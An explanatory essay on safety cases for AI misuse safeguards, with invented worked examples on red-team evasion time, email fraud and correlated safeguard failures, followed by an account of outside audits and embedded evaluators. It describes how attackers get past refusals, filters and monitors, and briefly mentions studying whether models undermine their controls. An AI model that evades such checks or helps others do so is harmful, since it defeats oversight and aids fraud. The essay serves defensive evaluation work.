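A developer usually has several kinds of evidence that a safeguard will work, such as red-team results, a filter's error rate and a trial with novices. A safety case combines them into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has a top claim, sub-claims that together imply it, evidence for each sub-claim, and a statement of remaining doubts. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

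*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model could not help someone much to cause harm, even if it cooperated. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could help but argues that safeguards prevent it from doing so. A red team's failure to get past the safeguards supports only a control case.

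Writing the argument out shows how many claims it depends on. Suppose a top claim depends on ten sub-claims all being true, and the developer is 95% sure of each. If the sub-claims are independent, the developer should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control case for a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk above a set threshold. It depends on three main sub-claims:

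- Helping novices along one particular path is the only way the assistant could raise the risk that far.
- The safeguards, and the developer's rules for responding to new attacks, keep the risk along that path below the threshold.
- The safeguards stay in place.

Most of the work goes into the second sub-claim. Experts on the threat first write a set of requests that represent what an attacker would need. Red teamers then try to get useful answers from the model, and the developer records how many requests each red teamer gets answered over time. The developer pays the red teamers for succeeding and gives them no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

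Red teamers keep their accounts during the test so that bans don't interrupt the search. Whenever the system would have banned them, the developer adds time to their total. A separate team sets the amount by finding out how long it takes to get a new account.

The developer now knows roughly how much the safeguards would slow an attacker down, and can use this to estimate the attacker's chance of success:

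chance after (r/Q + E) days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without safeguards

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has had fulfilled, Q is the number fulfilled per day without safeguards, and E is the total time spent evading safeguards to get all r fulfilled. An attacker who needs 100 answers and can use five a day would take 20 days with an unprotected assistant. If evading the safeguards adds 30 days, the attacker needs 50 days, and many people will have given up by then.

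In the following invented example, half of the attackers give up after 20 days and half after 50:

| | Chance of success after 20 days | After 50 days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 10% | 6% |

With ten attempts a year, the unprotected assistant would cause an average of 1.2 extra successes a year, and the protected one 0.3. The developer multiplies this figure by the damage from one success and compares the result with the threshold.

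Only one of the seven inputs to this calculation, the time spent evading safeguards, comes from red teaming. Experts have to judge four of the others: how many people try each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success does, and how likely success is without the assistant. Tests of the model's abilities help them estimate the remaining two, the value of Q and the chance of success with an unprotected assistant. If there were 100 attempts a year instead of ten, the risk would be ten times as high, however carefully the red team had worked.

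Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They recommend cautious estimates, although a developer that is too cautious in every estimate will keep raising false alarms. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so it would underestimate the risk if the assistant made a difficult project look feasible and more people tried it.

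Someone may also publish a universal jailbreak after release, so the hypothetical developer keeps its red team working and lets it look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. The developer also promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation in which every safeguard suddenly failed, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. The three-month figure depends on the inputs chosen for the simulation, and the one-month limit is arbitrary.

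A month would be far too slow for a harm that takes a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such harms as an open question. They add that their kind of case is hard to justify when a few requests can do serious damage or when there are many routes to the harm. Both are true of email fraud.

### A small case about email fraud

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its new chatbot will not materially increase email fraud. "Materially" needs a number, so the top claim might be that the release will raise the number of people defrauded by email by less than 5% over a year. Four sub-claims would make this true:

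| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Swindlers who would try the chatbot commit at most 20% of email fraud | Experts' judgement, police records | Largely a guess |
| The chatbot at most doubles the number of people such a swindler defrauds | An uplift trial | Volunteers are not criminals, and a trial may ignore the number of emails sent |
| Refusals and filters turn away at least half of these swindlers | Red teaming by people who imitate swindlers | Swindlers may ask only for harmless text |
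| Monitoring stops the rest, on average, after a quarter of the year | Mock scams that testers run without telling the investigators | Real swindlers may be harder to notice |

The largest increase consistent with all four is

20% × (2 − 1) × 50% × 25% = 2.5%

which leaves some margin below 5%. All of these values are invented, but the calculation shows how much each kind of evidence matters.

Red teaming contributes to the third sub-claim, and a single scam email would not overturn it. If every swindler got past the refusals and filters, but the chatbot made them only 1.2 times as successful, the increase would be 20% × 0.2 × 100% × 25%, or 1%. The top claim would still be true even if a newspaper got scam emails from the chatbot on every attempt.

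A different result from an uplift trial could overturn the claim even if the red team's findings stayed the same. In the 2024 phishing trial by Heiding and colleagues, people clicked on AI-written emails 4.5 times as often as on adapted spam. If the chatbot increased the number of victims by the same factor, fraud would increase by 8.75%. If it also let each swindler send twice as many emails, the factor would be 9 and fraud would increase by 20%. A trial that counts only clicks per email could therefore miss much of the harm.

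The developer has to estimate the effect of monitoring before the new chatbot has any users. It could run the mock scams on an earlier model's service, or release the new chatbot to a small group first. If the mock swindlers in such a test typically operated for more than half a year before anyone stopped them, the increase would exceed 5%, even with the other three values unchanged.

After release, the clearest evidence against the case for release would come from fraud investigators who traced many victims to people who had used the chatbot without being detected. National fraud totals would be less useful, because fraud rises and falls for many other reasons.

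The choice of comparison also needs care. If swindlers could use a rival chatbot instead, releasing this one might make almost no difference to the amount of fraud. But every developer could make the same argument, and each might be right about its own chatbot even if the chatbots together caused a large increase in fraud.

### When safeguards fail together

The calculation treats refusals, filters and monitoring as if they failed independently, but a swindler who asks for an ordinary charity appeal may get past all three. They can also use another service to send that email to 10,000 people, so the developer may see only a single harmless-looking request. If every swindler worked this way, the last two sub-claims would both be false, and the increase would be 20% × 1 × 100% × 100%, or 20%.

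Developers rely heavily on layers of protection. OpenAI says its layers reduce its dependence on any single safeguard, and that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on closed test environments alone. A layer adds protection only to the extent that it stops attempts the other layers miss.

Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10% of attempts. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

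0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the same attempts defeat all three, the share is 10%, and the second and third safeguards add nothing.

Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of combining safeguards. If 1% of attempts get past all three safeguards for the same reason, and the other failures are independent, about 1.07% get through in total. That is more than ten times the 0.1% that would get through if all failures were independent. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the total only to about 1.01%.

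A universal jailbreak is one possible shared weakness. Another is that a model's refusal training, a filter and an account monitor may all rely on the same text. A check that uses different information, such as whether the charity is on a public register, is more likely to catch what the others miss.

Testers can look for shared weaknesses by sending the same attempts to every safeguard and recording which ones each attempt defeats. They have to let an attempt continue after one safeguard catches it to learn how the others would respond. If three safeguards each independently miss 100 of 1,000 attempts, about one attempt should get past all three. If ten do, the safeguards probably share a weakness.

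These figures apply to single attempts, so the developer still needs some way to stop people who keep trying.

### Developers as judges of their own cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI's complexity makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions and pausing a run automatically when a monitor detects serious misbehaviour. The guidelines cover only training, so they do not commit OpenAI to making a case for releasing a chatbot.

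In November, OpenAI said it had begun using safety cases. It reviews safety at each stage of development, and its internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI therefore both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough.

The fraud case shows why this arrangement is risky. A developer can release its chatbot if it assumes an uplift ratio of 2 but not if it assumes 4.5. It could choose the lower value in good faith, but it has a reason to prefer that value if it earns money from the release.

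Involving outsiders early also has practical advantages. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders cannot learn about these procedures through prompts alone. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to do such work for developers, but the point about timing is correct regardless.

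### Audits and outside evaluators

Developers have made two kinds of voluntary commitment to outside scrutiny. The first is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing it as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Neither description specifies how much an evaluator must be able to see.

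The second is a promise to embed evaluators inside the company. In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR the kind of access an employee has, and said that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish all the relevant information, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, but that evaluators can study it and report their conclusions.

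OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and another research group, Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). They would therefore largely not cover a claim about customers committing email fraud.

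Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory for frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). These developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. If a developer breaks the law, the state's attorney general can seek as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the Act sets requirements for auditor competence, conflict-of-interest checks and the publication of reports, and that California and New York do not require such audits.

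Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that an Illinois auditor checks compliance with the Act's requirements for a safety framework. The auditor does not judge whether the model is safe. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes the framework as covering catastrophic risks, so a developer could presumably pass without examining email fraud.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a stronger system, with compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. OpenAI has proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a shared threshold of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας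 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes, however, that the proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

### Can outsiders judge well enough?

A common reply is that outsiders know too little about these systems to judge them. Developers have the training records and the staff who built the model, while an evaluator may have six people and a few months. Critics of OpenAI's pilot agree that access is a problem. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

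Evaluators' freedom to publish is also in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic disputed this, saying that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information but does not seek to approve full reports. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may remove evidence because it is confidential, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals limit its conclusions.

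Developers control this access, so they can't reasonably use its absence to justify going without independent judgement. The shortage of expertise is harder to fix. My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that a legislator answered the same doubt during the debate on the bill by pointing to small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could do the audits. But large firms may have other business with the companies they examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which is also paying for the evaluation.

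Evaluators need less access and expertise if they test specific claims instead of trying to judge a whole company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that developers state their safety claims and outsiders try to verify or disprove them. Developers can then give evaluators the access that each claim requires. To test whether a model is hiding something, evaluators may need its training records. To test the fraud case, they could run mock scams on the public service and ask the developer afterwards when, if ever, it noticed them. To check the answer, they would need the developer's monitoring records but not the model's weights.

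Someone must also decide whether a useful chatbot justifies a 5% increase in fraud. The answer depends on whose losses count and how much, and neither the developer nor an auditor has special expertise in judging that.
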